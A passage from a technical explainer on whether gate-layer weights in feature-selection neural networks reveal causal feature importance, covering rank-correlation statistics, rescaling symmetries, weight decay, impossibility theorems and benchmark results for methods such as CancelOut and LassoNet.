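Rho averages zero across unrelated rankings, but it varies by chance from one pair to another. Its standard error without ties is 1/√(n − 1), or 0.23 for 20 features. With that many features, rho must be above 0.45 or below −0.45 to be statistically significant at the usual 5% level, according to the test in the Encyclopedia of Mathematics' *Spearman coefficient of rank correlation*. Tau has a standard error of 0.16 for 20 features, so a tau of 0.35 is stronger evidence that two rankings are related than a rho of 0.35.

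This formula is only approximate for very short lists, but we can count their possible orders instead. Four features have 24 possible orders, so a gate layer that ranked the kiosk's four columns at random would match the causal ranking exactly one time in 24. For five features, *Probabilities of the Spearman Correlation* gives the probability of a perfect match by chance as 0.008.

For other measures, it is safest to compare the score with the scores obtained by repeatedly shuffling the feature names in one ranking. *Standardization of Weighted Ranking Correlation Coefficients* (2025) warns that weighted rank correlations do not, in general, average zero for unrelated rankings. Vigna's version does average zero when there are no ties, because reversing one ranking reverses the sign of every pair, but measures that combine the weights differently may not.

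Shuffling and the formulas both treat the features as interchangeable, so they understate how much rho varies by chance when many features are near-copies. If 20 features form ten pairs and the members of each pair always rank next to each other, there are effectively only ten items to order, and the standard error of rho is about 0.33 instead of 0.23.

To measure how precise the score is, which a comparison with chance doesn't show, we need to repeat the steps that could have turned out differently by drawing a new sample of rows, retraining the network and estimating the effects again, then recalculate the agreement. Testing only some of the features adds another source of error, and Xie and Al-Moubayed conclude that one draw of 20 features is not enough to support a claim of faithfulness.

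### The ceiling set by unstable rankings

If retraining changes the gate ranking, the rankings cannot all agree with one fixed causal ranking. Suppose k training runs give rankings whose pairwise correlations average r. Their mean correlation with any fixed ranking can be at most

√{[1 + (k − 1)r] / k}

To see why, rescale the positions in each ranking so that they have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1 across the features. Rho between two rankings is then the covariance of their rescaled positions. Now average the rescaled positions over the k runs, feature by feature. The variance of this average is the sum of k variances of 1 and k(k − 1) covariances that average r, divided by k²:

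[k + k(k − 1)r] / k² = [1 + (k − 1)r] / k

The mean correlation between the runs and the fixed ranking equals the covariance between the runs' average and the fixed ranking. This covariance cannot exceed the product of the two standard deviations. The fixed ranking's standard deviation is 1, so the limit is the standard deviation of the average, which is the square root above. Vigna shows that tau is also a kind of cosine between two lists of numbers, with one entry per pair of features, so the same limit holds for tau.

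The ceiling is √0.6 = 0.77 with five runs and r at 0.5, and 0.61 with ten runs and r at 0.3. It approaches √r as the number of runs grows. Figueroa Barraza and colleagues report only one ranking per dataset for the FS layer, so we cannot calculate a ceiling for their results.

The limit applies to the mean, so a single run may exceed it, but identifying that run requires the causal ranking. Averaging the runs before the comparison can also raise the score, though the averaged ranking doesn't describe any one of the networks. If five runs with r at 0.5 have a mean rho of 0.60 with the causal ranking, their average positions correlate with it at 0.60/0.77 = 0.77.

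The ceiling also applies only if the causal ranking stays the same from run to run. A ranking by effects on the outcome does stay the same, because retraining a network doesn't change what causes ice cream sales. A ranking by input effects may change, since one kiosk network might rely on the hatch thermometer and the next on the wall thermometer. Each gate ranking could then correctly describe its own network. Unstable gate weights therefore rule out consistent agreement with the causes of sales, but they don't prove that any of the rankings is unfaithful.

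High stability, however, does little to show that a layer's rankings match causal influence. For rho, the expression under the square root is Kendall's W, a standard measure of agreement among several rankings. *Hidden Activations are not Enough I* (2026) cautions that W measures agreement regardless of what the rankings agree on. A layer that always ranked the features by their column number would have a W of 1.

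### What to report

A rank correlation of 0.6 means little unless the report also states which causal effect it concerns, since the same gate ranking can match the input effects and contradict the effects on the outcome. The report also needs to name the measure, with any settings such as k or p, and give the number of features, the treatment of ties, an interval and a comparison with chance. An adequate statement, with invented numbers, might be:

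Over ten training runs with 20 features, tau-b between the gate weights and the absolute input effects of the same network averaged 0.45 (95% interval 0.36 to 0.54, from resampling the rows and retraining). Four features had a gate weight of zero in every run, and their effects were all within error of zero, so we treated them as tied in both rankings. When we shuffled the feature names in the causal rankings, the average reached 0.33 in 2% of shuffles. The feature with the largest effect ranked third by gate weight in seven of the ten runs.

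## What mathematics says a gate weight can and cannot reveal

In most gate layers, the gate weights can be in any order without changing the network's forecasts. The trained network therefore has no single gate order for an agreement score to compare with a causal order.

The network multiplies each feature's value by its gate weight, g, and then by a connection weight for each hidden unit in the first layer. The list v holds that feature's connection weights. If we multiply g by a positive number c and divide every entry of v by c, the products stay the same, and so does every forecast. The table shows two versions of a kiosk network with two features and two hidden units.

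| | Version A | Version B |
|---|---|---|
| Price: gate weight | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Price: first-layer weights | 0.8 and −0.6 | 3.2 and −2.4 |
| Price: products | 0.64 and −0.48 | 0.64 and −0.48 |
| Sunshine: gate weight | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Sunshine: first-layer weights | 3 and 4 | 0.75 and 1 |
| Sunshine: products | 0.6 and 0.8 | 0.6 and 0.8 |

Price ranks first in version A and sunshine ranks first in version B, but both versions give the same output for every input. The gate weights sum to 1 in both versions, so the FS layer's penalty is zero for both. With more features, we can choose any positive gate weights and adjust the first-layer weights to keep the outputs the same.

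*Algorithmic Regularization in Learning Deep Homogeneous Models* (Du, Hu and Lee, 2018) describes the same freedom to rescale weights between whole layers of a ReLU network. In a gate layer, each feature can be rescaled separately, so rescaling can change the features' ranking.

The exception is a gate weight of exactly zero, which always means the input has no effect. But a feature with no effect can still have a large gate weight if its first-layer weights are zero. Suwa and colleagues freeze the first layer before training the gates, which also prevents rescaling because the first-layer weights can't change to compensate. Applying a tanh after the gate would prevent exact rescaling too, but a ReLU would not.

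Rescaling a gate does not change the first-layer strength, s, which is the gate weight times the norm of v (the square root of the sum of its squared entries). In both versions, s is 0.8 for price and 1.0 for sunshine.

### What weight decay adds

Since rescaling leaves the prediction error unchanged, any other term in the training loss can decide between the versions. A common one is weight decay, which adds a constant times the sum of the squared weights. Suppose it applies to the first layer, and the gate weights must sum to 1. A feature with strength s and gate weight g has first-layer weights with a norm of s/g, so training tries to reduce

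s₁²/g₁² + s₂²/g₂² + … + sₙ²/gₙ²

At the minimum, moving a little gate weight from one feature to another cannot lower this sum. The slope for each feature, which is 2s²/g³ in size, must therefore be equal across features. It follows that g³ is proportional to s², and

g is proportional to s^(2/3)

In this case the gate weights rank the features in the same order as their strengths, but the ratios between the weights are smaller. A feature eight times as strong gets a gate weight only four times as large. For the kiosk network, the sum of squares is 26.0 in version A and 17.6 in version B. Its minimum is 6.5, with gate weights of 0.46 for price and 0.54 for sunshine.

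The rule holds under some changes to the penalty. If the pull towards a sum of 1 is weak, the gate weights settle at a higher total but keep the same proportions. An L1 penalty on the gate weights, with weight decay on the first layer, also gives the power 2/3. Squared decay on both gives the power 1/2 instead, which still preserves the order. But if the layer caps gate weights at 1, several strong features may tie at the cap.

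Training also has to run long enough to reach the minimum. With a decay constant of 0.0001 and a learning rate of 0.001, weight decay under plain gradient descent shrinks a weight by only two ten-millionths of its value per step. Someone who stops training once the forecasts are good may stop long before weight decay has sorted the gates.

### Without weight decay, the starting weights matter

Even without any penalty, training does not wander freely among the rescaled versions. Du and colleagues studied gradient flow, an idealized form of gradient descent with infinitely small steps. They proved that for every unit in a ReLU or linear network, the squared norm of its incoming weights minus the squared norm of its outgoing weights stays constant during training. If we treat a gated feature as a unit with one incoming weight, the conserved quantity is

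D = g² − ‖v‖²

Let G be the gradient of the loss with respect to the products g × v. By the chain rule, the loss has gradient G·v with respect to the gate weight g, and g × G with respect to v. Under gradient flow, g² and ‖v‖² therefore both change at the rate −2g(G·v), so their difference stays fixed. *Gradient flow dynamics of shallow ReLU networks for square loss* (2022) proves a law of the same form for a hidden unit's single output weight and its incoming weights.

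Combining D with the strength s = g‖v‖ gives the final gate weight:

g² = [D + √(D² + 4s²)] / 2

If D is the same for every feature, a stronger feature always has a larger gate weight. The FS layer starts all its gate weights at the same value, but random first-layer weights give each feature a different D. In the earlier training example, price started with a gate weight of 0.25 and a first-layer weight of −1.0, so its D is −0.94. Sunshine started with a gate weight of 0.25 and a first-layer weight of 0.4, so its D is −0.10. If training ends with a strength of 0.7 for price and 0.5 for sunshine, their gate weights will be 0.61 and 0.67. Sunshine ranks first even though it is weaker, because its first-layer weight started with a smaller magnitude.

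A wider hidden layer reduces the role of luck. With 64 hidden units and normally distributed starting weights, the norm of v varies by about 9% from one feature to another. If the first-layer weights start much larger than the gate weights and remain so, each gate weight is roughly the strength divided by the starting norm, so two features whose strengths differ by less than 10% could easily be ranked in the wrong order. Very small starting weights help more, because every D is then close to zero and g is close to √s.

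Real training follows the law only loosely. *Optimizer Geometry Sets the Pace* (2026) notes that each finite step can add an imbalance on the order of the squared step size. In the hand-worked step, the price gate rises from 0.25 to 0.27 and its first-layer weight moves from −1.0 to −1.005, so D goes from −0.9375 to −0.9371. This change is tiny, but such changes can add up over thousands of training steps. The FS layer's penalty also changes D, because it applies to the gate weights but not to the first layer.

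The training algorithm matters more. Marcotte, Gribonval and Peyré (2024), in *Keep the Momentum*, prove that no such law remains for ReLU networks trained with momentum, which carries part of each step over into the next. Adam, a widely used algorithm, uses momentum and also divides each weight's step by a running measure of that weight's recent gradients. *The Loss Does Not See the Basis, but Adam Does* (2026) shows that the balance between layers is conserved when all weights share one divisor but can drift when each has its own. For two-layer linear networks under an idealized Adam, *Transformative or Conservative?* (2025) found no conservation law by numerical search, except when each layer has a single weight, in which case the difference between the two weights' absolute values stays constant. Training a gate layer with Adam and no weight decay therefore gives no general guarantee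 that the gate order follows strength.

### Strength limits influence but does not measure it

Even if the gate order follows strength, the later layers determine how much of that strength reaches the output. Suppose both hidden units of the kiosk network are active, and the output adds the first and subtracts the second. Raising price by one unit then changes the forecast by 0.64 + 0.48 = 1.12, while raising sunshine by one unit changes it by 0.6 − 0.8 = −0.2. Sunshine is the stronger feature, but its input effect is less than a fifth the size of price's because its two paths nearly cancel. If the output added both units instead, price would change the forecast by 0.16 and sunshine by 1.4, even though the gate weights and first-layer weights would be the same.

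Later layers can also block a feature. A ReLU unit with a large enough negative bias outputs zero for every row, so a feature has no effect through that unit, whatever its gate weight. A large output weight can instead make a feature with a small gate weight influential.

For a network with one hidden layer of ReLU units, strength does set an upper limit:

change in forecast ≤ norm of the output weights × s × change in the feature

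A ReLU never enlarges a change, and the output weights can magnify the hidden layer's total change by at most their norm. In the example that norm is 1.41, so a one-unit change in price can change the output by at most 1.13, and a one-unit change in sunshine by at most 1.41. Sorting the features by strength therefore sorts them by these limits. With a single hidden unit, this is also the true order of input effects, because every feature then passes through the same later steps.

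Strengths also depend on how the hidden units are scaled. If we multiply the first hidden unit's incoming weights and constant by 10 and divide its output weight by 10, the forecasts stay the same. But the strength of price becomes 6.42 and that of sunshine 6.05, so price now ranks first. Weight decay on the output layer would discourage such uneven scaling, but the strengths would then partly reflect the decay setting.

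A gate weight also depends on the units of its input. If the owner records prices in cents instead of euros, a network can make the same forecasts with a gate weight on price that is a hundredth as large. Dividing each column by its standard deviation removes the effect of this arbitrary choice, and users should do so before reading any gate ranking.

### Two copies of one measurement

The penalty behind the 2/3 rule also affects what the network learns from correlated features. Substituting the best gate weights into the sum of squares gives its minimum value:

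[s₁^(2/3) + s₂^(2/3) + … + sₙ^(2/3)]³

Suppose the kiosk's two identical thermometers are the only features, and their products point in the same direction across the hidden units. Only their combined strength affects the forecasts, so we can fix it at 1 and vary the split. The penalty falls as the split becomes more unequal, from 2 when each thermometer carries half the strength to 1.97 at 60–40, 1.51 at 90–10, and 1 when one thermometer carries all of it.

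Which thermometer ranks first depends on the starting weights. If they give the hatch thermometer a lead, as in the hand-worked step, weight decay widens it. After another random start, the wall thermometer could rank first and the hatch thermometer's gate weight could end close to zero.

In an ordinary network without gates, weight decay favours splitting the weight equally between two copies of a feature. It penalizes the squared first-layer weights, so two weights of ½ incur a total penalty of ½, compared with 1 for a single weight of 1. Adding a gate layer can therefore make a network that would have relied on both copies rely mostly on one. The ranking may describe the gated network correctly and still be a poor guide to an ordinary network trained on the same table.

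Real thermometers give slightly different readings, and averaging them cancels some of the error, so sharing lowers the prediction loss. The outcome then depends on how noisy the thermometers are and how strong the decay is. With other features present, concentrating on one copy still reduces the penalty, but by less than half.

### Why no single list can fit every good model

Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, make a general theorem out of this kind of disagreement. They consider three properties of a ranking:

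- A faithful ranking puts one feature above another whenever the model's importance score does.
- A stable ranking is the same for every model in the class.
- A complete ranking puts every pair of features in order, with no ties.

They prove that no ranking can be faithful, stable and complete if the class contains models that score some pair of features in opposite orders. Suppose one kiosk network scores the hatch thermometer higher and another scores the wall thermometer higher. A complete ranking must put one ahead of the other, say the hatch. If the ranking is also stable, it must put the hatch ahead for both networks, so it is not faithful to the second.

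The argument is correct, but it nearly restates its assumption that good models disagree, so its conclusion depends mostly on whether they do. Caraker and colleagues support this assumption with a symmetry argument. If two columns are interchangeable in the data, we can swap everything attached to them in any trained network. The new network predicts equally well on average, but the two columns' scores are swapped. This works for gate layers, where it means swapping the two gate weights together with their first-layer weights.

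It shows that the opposite model exists, but not that training will find it. The claim that the order is a coin flip also requires a training method that favors no column and scores that never tie. Caraker and colleagues describe their argument against ties as informal. They say that for neural networks, the result depends on whether training produces a dominant feature in each correlated group. The penalty on two thermometers suggests that a gate layer with weight decay would produce one.

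"Faithful" also has a narrower meaning here than in the rest of the discussion. It means only that the ranking matches a given score, whether or not the score itself is right. Sorting features by gate weight therefore always gives a ranking that is faithful to the gate weights, whatever the network does with them.

Most of the evidence concerns SHAP scores for gradient-boosted trees, which add many small decision trees one after another. Caraker and colleagues trained 50 such models on a breast cancer dataset with 30 features. Two measurements with a correlation of 0.98 changed order in 48% of comparisons between models. Another pair, with a correlation of 0.82 but clearly different importance, changed order in only 2%. In a dataset of 32,581 loans, three pairs were correlated at 0.5 or more and none was unstable. Correlation therefore makes a ranking unstable only if the two features are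 also about equally important, although the paper's abstract says that ranking collinear pairs "reduces to a coin flip".

It is unclear how close to equal the coefficients must be for the ranking to flip. For two features with a correlation of 0.9 and coefficients that differ by 0.2, one of the paper's tables gives a flip rate of 48% and another gives zero, apparently for the same setting. The formulas for trees are also rough. At a correlation of 0.9, the main formula predicts that a tree model will use the favoured feature 5.3 times as often as its partner, but the measured ratios were between 1.3 and 2.5.

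The one test on ordinary neural networks used the same breast cancer data. Across 20 networks, 87% of the 435 feature pairs changed order more than a tenth of the time, compared with 37% for the trees. Recomputing the scores for a single fixed network produced such changes in only 11% of pairs, so most of the instability came from retraining. By the paper's grouping, only 69% of the pairs lie within correlated groups, so correlation cannot explain all of the instability. None of the tests involved a gate layer.

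The three authors describe themselves as independent researchers. They checked their theorems with Lean, a program that verifies formal proofs, and used an AI coding assistant to write many of those proofs. Lean confirms that the conclusions follow from the assumptions, but not that the assumptions describe real training. A reader can check the central theorem by hand, without Lean, but the claims about trees and averaging need more caution.

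### Measuring a whole set of good models

Peer-reviewed work had already measured this disagreement. A Rashomon set contains every model of a given kind whose error is within a chosen margin of the best. *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful* (2018) calculates the lowest and highest importance that a feature has anywhere in this set, a range called model class reliance. At the kiosk, the range for the hatch thermometer would run from zero, for networks that use only the wall thermometer, to the full importance of temperature.

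Separate importance ranges for the two thermometers can hide the fact that every good model must use at least one of them. *Variable Importance Clouds* (2019) therefore represents each model as a point whose coordinates are its importance scores for all the features. The kiosk's cloud of points would show one thermometer's score falling as the other's rises.

Sometimes the same features rank highest in every good model. *Exploring the Whole Rashomon Set of Sparse Decision Trees* (2022) lists every good small tree for several datasets. In a dataset about whether people would accept a coupon for a bar, the two most important features in every good tree were both records of how often they visit bars, so any one of those trees would have identified the same top two.

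Nobody can list every good neural network in this way. *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful* left the calculation for neural networks as an open problem, and retraining from new random starts reaches only the models that training tends to find. *The Rashomon Importance Distribution* (2023) reports that existing importance measures can be unstable even when computed over a whole Rashomon set, and proposes a distribution of importance across all good models instead. A gate ranking that stays the same over ten training runs is encouraging, but another network that ranks the features differently may predict just as well.

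### What scores for a single model leave out

A different theorem concerns one fixed model, with no retraining. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, ask whether someone who sees only a feature's score can tell how the prediction responds to that feature near a particular row. They consider scores with two properties. Complete scores add up to the difference between the prediction and the average prediction over a set of reference rows. Linear scores treat each feature on its own when the model is a plain sum of separate effects. SHAP and integrated gradients have both properties. (Caraker and colleagues summarize the theorem as proving that the two cannot coexist, which is a mistake.)

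Suppose a kiosk model uses only temperature and forecasts sales of 100 cones at 20 degrees. With one feature, a complete score must equal the forecast minus the average forecast. If the average over the reference days is 130, the score is −30, whether the forecast rises or falls with temperature around 20 degrees. A second model could behave identically near 20 degrees but forecast fewer sales on hot days, giving an average of 70 and a score of +30. The scores differ because of forecasts for days far from 20 degrees, which are irrelevant to how either model responds to temperature near 20 degrees.

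Bilodeau and colleagues prove that this can happen for any feature if the class of models is flexible enough to change its behaviour far from the row. For any two local behaviours, such as rising and falling, they construct models that differ in this way but receive the same score. No test based on the score is therefore guaranteed to beat random guessing. This result concerns the worst case, so they also trained ten networks on each of eight real datasets. SHAP and integrated gradients were close to random guessing at finding which direction to move a feature and whether the prediction was sensitive to it. On simple tabular data, the network's plain slope could do better.

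The theorem does not directly cover gate weights, because they don't add up to a prediction. But gate weights are less informative about the same questions, because each weight is the same for every row, and rescaling can change it without changing the model's output for any input.

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend defining the question first, then running the model many times with changed inputs. For a gate layer, this means measuring how each input affects the model's output, which rescaling the weights cannot change.

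### Averaging over networks and reporting ties

Caraker and colleagues respond to their own theorem by giving up completeness. They train many models, average each feature's score, and report a tie when the averages are too close to separate. On artificial data with correlations from 0.5 to 0.9, a single tree model's ranking changed order within correlated groups in 16% to 19% of comparisons. Averaging over 25 models reduced this to between 3% and 4%.

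The number of models needed depends on the pair. To keep the chance of a reversed order at 5%, they derive

M = 2.71 × σ² / Δ²

where Δ is the true gap between the two average scores, and σ is the standard deviation of the gap from model to model. For the two breast cancer measurements with a correlation of 0.98, Δ/σ is about 0.15, so M is about 120. In their experiment the order still changed 30% of the time with 25 models, and never with 50. But they had only 50 models in total. If they drew each group without repeats, there was only one possible group of 50, and it could not disagree with itself.

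To decide on a tie, they compare the average gap with its standard error, σ/√M. If 25 networks give an average gap of 0.05 with a standard deviation of 0.2, the standard error is 0.04. The gap is 1.25 standard errors, below the usual threshold of 1.96, so the two features tie. This kind of tie may only mean that there were too few runs to separate the features.

For gate layers, input effects are the best quantity to average across trained networks, because rescaling can change both gate weights and strengths without changing the network's output. The average describes what this kind of network tends to rely on. To learn which thermometer to protect from accidental heating, the owner would need to measure input effects in the network in use.

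Averaging across networks can also lower the rank of a quantity that several features measure. Suppose temperature has an importance of 0.6 in every network, all of it assigned to the hatch thermometer in half of them and to the wall thermometer in the rest, while price has 0.4. Each thermometer then averages 0.3, and both rank below price. Changing the two thermometers together and scoring them as one group would put temperature first. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) shows theoretically that group scores can succeed where scores for single features fail, even for very simple functions with just one group of correlated features.

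## Tests on data where the relevant features are known

The mathematics shows that a gate ranking can be wrong, but we need experiments to find out how often it is. In a planted-feature test, the experimenter generates the data and so knows in advance which features are relevant, which nobody knows for real data.

The experimenter fills a table with random numbers, picks a few columns as the planted features, and calculates the outcome from them with a formula. The other columns are decoys that don't affect the outcome. A gate layer trained on this table should rank the planted features above the decoys. Suwa and colleagues tested their post-hoc layer on data of this kind, including a set in which points cluster around the corners of a many-dimensional cube and the planted features are the corners' coordinates.

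Suppose the formula is

outcome = 3A + B + 0.2C + noise

and the table also has 17 decoys, with every column on the same scale. The usual score is the share of planted features in the top three places. All six orders of A, B and C then score 100%, including the one that puts C first, although A's effect is 15 times as large as C's. Ranking a decoy above A costs a third of the score, and so does ranking one above C. The formula gives the size of each effect, so the experimenter could also compare the orders with a rank correlation. The benchmarks below don't do this. They score only which features a method finds, which is an easier task than putting them in order.

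### Rings and switches

The benchmark with the most detail on gate layers comes from Passemiers, Folco and colleagues, in *A quantitative benchmark of neural network feature selection methods*, a 2024 journal article that grew out of their 2023 preprint, *How Good Neural Networks Interpretation Methods Really Are?* They built five artificial datasets of 1,000 rows, each half positive and half negative. In four of them, every column holds random numbers spread evenly between 0 and 1, and these rules decide which rows are positive:

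- Ring: the first two values, plotted as a point, lie within 0.1151 of a circle of radius 0.35 around the centre of the square.
- Exclusive-or: exactly one of the two values is above 0.5, as with the staircase switches.
- Ring or exclusive-or: four planted features, with a row positive if either rule holds.
- Ring, exclusive-or or sum: six planted features, where the third rule is that two further values plus some noise add up to at least 1.4074.

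In the combined datasets, the cutoffs are stricter so that half the rows stay positive. Under the first two rules, no feature has a linear relation to the outcome, so linear methods cannot detect the relevant features. A ring feature still carries some information by itself, unlike an exclusive-or feature.

Passemiers and colleagues started with only the planted columns and added decoys until the table had 2,048 columns. At each size they trained every method six times, each time holding out a different sixth of the rows. The methods built into a network were CancelOut, LassoNet, a concrete selector, FSNet (which also selects a fixed number of features) and DeepPINK, which makes each feature compete with an artificial copy that has no relation to the outcome. They tried CancelOut with its usual sigmoid and with a softmax, which forces the weights to sum to 1.

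Passemiers and colleagues also changed CancelOut's penalty. The original L1 penalty pulls the values before the sigmoid towards zero, and the sigmoid of zero is 0.5, so an irrelevant feature would drift towards a weight of 0.5 rather than a low one. They penalized the sum of the weights instead, so their results may overstate how well the published design works.

The comparison included ten post-hoc methods, applied to an ordinary network with two hidden layers of 16 units, and several methods that use no network. One of these, mRMR, selects features that are informative about the outcome but repeat each other as little as possible. TreeSHAP calculates SHAP scores for a random forest. The table gives the percentage of planted features that each method ranked in the top p places, where p is the number planted, averaged over all dataset sizes.

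| Method | Ring | Exclusive-or | Ring or exclusive-or | All three rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random order | 18.2 | 18.2 | 20.0 | 25.0 |
| CancelOut, sigmoid | 34.1 | 60.6 | 37.5 | 55.8 |
| CancelOut, softmax | 26.5 | 31.8 | 24.6 | 40.3 |
| LassoNet | 34.8 | 81.8 | 44.6 | 64.2 |
| Concrete selector | 19.7 | 22.7 | 19.2 | 25.8 |
| FSNet | 20.5 | 18.2 | 21.2 | 25.3 |
| DeepPINK | 21.2 | 34.1 | 21.2 | 48.3 |
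| Ten post-hoc methods | 29.5–34.1 | 55.3–57.6 | 32.9–35.8 | 52.5–54.7 |
| Random forest | 100.0 | 54.5 | 88.8 | 85.3 |
| TreeSHAP | 100.0 | 40.2 | 81.7 | 78.3 |
| mRMR | 100.0 | 11.4 | 81.7 | 74.7 |

A random order scores 18% to 25%, calculated from the table sizes. These scores are so high because the smallest table has no decoys, so every method scores 100% on it. The concrete selector and FSNet are hardly better than chance on any of the four datasets.

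LassoNet is the best method on exclusive-or, although its penalty on direct paths puts the two switches at a disadvantage. It ranked both switches at the top in every run with up to 512 columns, but missed both in every run with 1,024 or 2,048. Random forests do worse because they split the rows on one feature at a time, and splitting on one switch leaves the share of positives unchanged.

The dataset with all three rules shows that finding the relevant features is little evidence that a method ranks them correctly. Each rule alone makes about a fifth of the rows positive, so the three pairs of features should rank about equally. Passemiers and colleagues report that networks tended to pick up the exclusive-or pair, while mRMR and the tree methods picked up the ring pair. Which pair came first depended on which patterns each kind of model learns easily.

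### Bad rankings or bad networks

The ten post-hoc methods work in different ways, but their scores on each dataset are within about five points of one another. Sigmoid CancelOut scores about the same or slightly higher. Most likely, the network itself limits all of these scores. On the ring data, every model except the random forest predicted little better than guessing once the table had more than 32 columns. If a network has not learned the rule, even a method that perfectly identifies what the network relies on will not find the planted features.

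Passemiers and colleagues checked this by training on decoys alone, without the early stopping they normally used to prevent overfitting. With 64 columns, the plain network could already fit the labels of all 1,000 rows, although nothing in the table was related to them. Sigmoid CancelOut was only marginally better. LassoNet did not fit the random labels even with 2,048 columns, which they attribute to its habit of checking each penalty setting on held-out rows. Tuning didn't rescue the plain network either. After up to 12 hours of automatic search per dataset, its AUROC was still 0.570 on the ring data and 0.576 on exclusive-or. (AUROC is the chance that a model scores a random positive row above a random negative one, so guessing gives 0.5.)

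The poor results for softmax CancelOut may matter for the FS layer, which the benchmark did not include, because both start every weight at 1/n. With 2,048 columns, each weight starts at about 0.0005, so the next layer receives inputs about 2,000 times smaller than usual. Passemiers and colleagues found that rescaling the values after the softmax gates improved training, but they left this out of the benchmark because it would have made the weights impossible to interpret. The FS layer may recover more easily because its weights can sum to more than 1, although this incurs a penalty. Someone should still test it on wide tables before relying on it for them.

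### Seven causes or 81 relevant features

The fifth dataset comes from a causal graph. Seven features cause the outcome, directly or through other features. Another 74 are correlates, which share a cause with the outcome but do not affect it. At the kiosk, the number of open parasols on the square would be a correlate, because people open parasols and buy cones when it is hot.

Passemiers and colleagues scored each ranking twice, once counting only the seven causes as correct and once counting all 81 relevant features. The table shows their percentages converted to average numbers of features.

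| Method | Causes in the top 7 | Causes in the top 14 | Causes or correlates in the top 81 |
|---|---|---|---|
| TreeSHAP | 2.0 | 3.0 | 10.9 |
| Random forest | 1.5 | 2.8 | 10.4 |
| CancelOut, sigmoid | 1.2 | 1.3 | 7.9 |
| mRMR | 1.2 | 1.3 | 5.3 |
| LassoNet | 1.0 | 1.0 | 5.5 |
| DeepPINK | 1.0 | 1.0 | 6.8 |
| Ten post-hoc methods | 0.8–1.0 | 1.0–1.2 | 7.4–8.0 |
| CancelOut, softmax | 0.7 | 1.7 | 5.7 |
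| Concrete selector | 0.2 | 0.8 | 4.0 |
| FSNet | 0 | 0 | 3.2 |

Nearly six of CancelOut's top seven features were not causes. For TreeSHAP, the best method, the number was five. Most of the small differences in the table are meaningless. For example, CancelOut's lead over LassoNet in the top seven comes from one extra causal feature in one of six training runs, and the runs share most of their rows.

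The scores don't quite establish the conclusion by Passemiers and colleagues that separating causal from spurious effects was too hard for these methods. A top seven made up entirely of correlates would score zero on causes, but so would one made up entirely of decoys, so a low score doesn't show that correlates pushed the causes down. The longer list doesn't settle the matter, because it doesn't show which of the relevant features are near the top. It does show that about 73 of CancelOut's top 81 features were neither causes nor correlates, so noise was at least as large a problem as confounding. Counting the correlates and decoys in each top seven would have distinguished the two problems.

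Better prediction did not lead to better recovery of causes either. On this dataset, LassoNet had an AUROC of 0.72 and sigmoid CancelOut had 0.58, but they found about the same number of causes.

Whether dropping a correlate hurts a method's score also depends on which features count as correct. mRMR ties with CancelOut and slightly outperforms the post-hoc methods when scored on causes in the top seven, but it does worse than all of them when scored on all relevant features, as we might expect of a method designed to avoid redundant features.

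A third answer key could use the definition in *Comparing Model-agnostic Feature Selection Methods through Relative Efficiency* (Zheng and Raskutti, 2025), which counts a feature as informative only if the outcome still depends on it once all the other features are known. If the table contains all the direct causes and none of the outcome's effects, only the direct causes meet this definition. Sunshine at the kiosk would not, because it acts only through temperature. A gate layer that gave such an indirect cause a weight of zero could reflect its network accurately and still lose a point for missing one of the seven.

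### Simulated genes

Meng, Sun and colleagues ran a much larger simulation for *A Reproducible and Unified Benchmark of Deep Learning Feature Selection*, a preprint. They simulated the activity of 26,000 genes and, separately, 350,000 SNPs, which are single-letter differences in DNA. They made 20, 100 or 500 of these variables causal, which here means that the formula for the outcome uses them. The formula took seven forms, from a straight line to interactions between variables.

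The comparison includes CancelOut, two other methods that select features during training (EAR-FS and GRACES), five post-hoc methods, and the lasso as a classical baseline. Of the post-hoc methods, DeepLIFT and GradientSHAP use the network's gradients or similar signals. LIME, feature ablation and occlusion change the inputs, and were too slow to run on the SNPs.

In the setting with 100 causal variables and 5,000 samples, the score is the share of the 100 that appear in the top 2% of the ranking, which contains 520 genes or 7,000 SNPs. A random order would find two of the 100 on average. Meng and colleagues present the results in charts whose scales run to about 40% for genes and 10% to 20% for SNPs, so no method came close to finding all 100. A method that found 40 of the causal genes would also have listed 480 other genes.

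They conclude that EAR-FS and GRACES did best overall, and that GRACES is more robust but needs more computation. They see post-hoc methods as more useful for checking a model than for choosing features. CancelOut also selects features during training, but they don't single it out, so building selection into the network was evidently not enough by itself. Classical methods stayed competitive when few variables mattered and their effects were close to linear.

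### Sample size and harder decoys

The number of rows per column matters in other tests too. *A Nonparametric Statistics Approach to Feature Selection in Deep Neural Networks* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested LassoNet and a 2021 method called DFS on data with five planted features. This DFS has a different design from the 2016 Deep Feature Selection layer of the same name. With 200 columns, LassoNet did markedly worse on a formula that multiplied some of the planted features together, while DFS caught up with the paper's own method as the number of rows grew. With 2,000 rows, both LassoNet and DFS deteriorated rapidly once the columns outnumbered the rows.

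These results come from a paper that proposes a rival method and runs LassoNet and DFS with their default settings. The paper acknowledges that tuning the networks might have helped. It scores each method by the share of planted features and the share of decoys it selects. Even a small share of the decoys can outnumber the planted features. With five planted features among 200, selecting 5% of the decoys means selecting about ten, twice the number of planted features.

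Other work tries to limit false selections in advance. *Provable FDR Control for Deep Feature Selection* (Sawaya, 2026) describes a procedure that approximately controls the false discovery rate, the expected share of selected features that are irrelevant. The procedure requires a network whose first layer connects every input to every unit. A gate layer connects each input only to its own gate, so applying the procedure to a network that starts with one would need further justification.

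Independent random numbers are also the easiest decoys to reject. *AutoNFS* (2025) compares its own method with stochastic gates, LassoNet and others on tables with extra columns made by multiplying pairs of original features. Such a column carries real information. If kiosk sales depended on price times sunshine, a column holding that product would be the best predictor in the table, and selecting it would be sensible. *AutoNFS* acknowledges that selecting these columns can be sensible, so its count of wrong selections has no clear meaning in this test.

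*AutoNFS* makes the fewest wrong selections, but the comparison favours it. The other methods had to select as many features as the original table contained, while *AutoNFS* chose its own, much smaller number. If only eight of 20 original features are useful, a method that must select 20 will include at least 12 that are not.

*SelectArena* (Schäfer, Matus and colleagues, 2026) added columns of random noise to 71 real datasets and measured what share of the selected features came from the original table. None of its 15 methods is a gate layer, but the results show how much the best method depends on the data. The F-test, which examines one feature at a time, was among the best at rejecting noise. Random forest importance was among the best for prediction but did not rank high at rejecting noise. On the ring and exclusive-or data of Passemiers and colleagues, where no planted feature has a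 straight-line relation to the outcome, an F-test would have almost nothing to detect.

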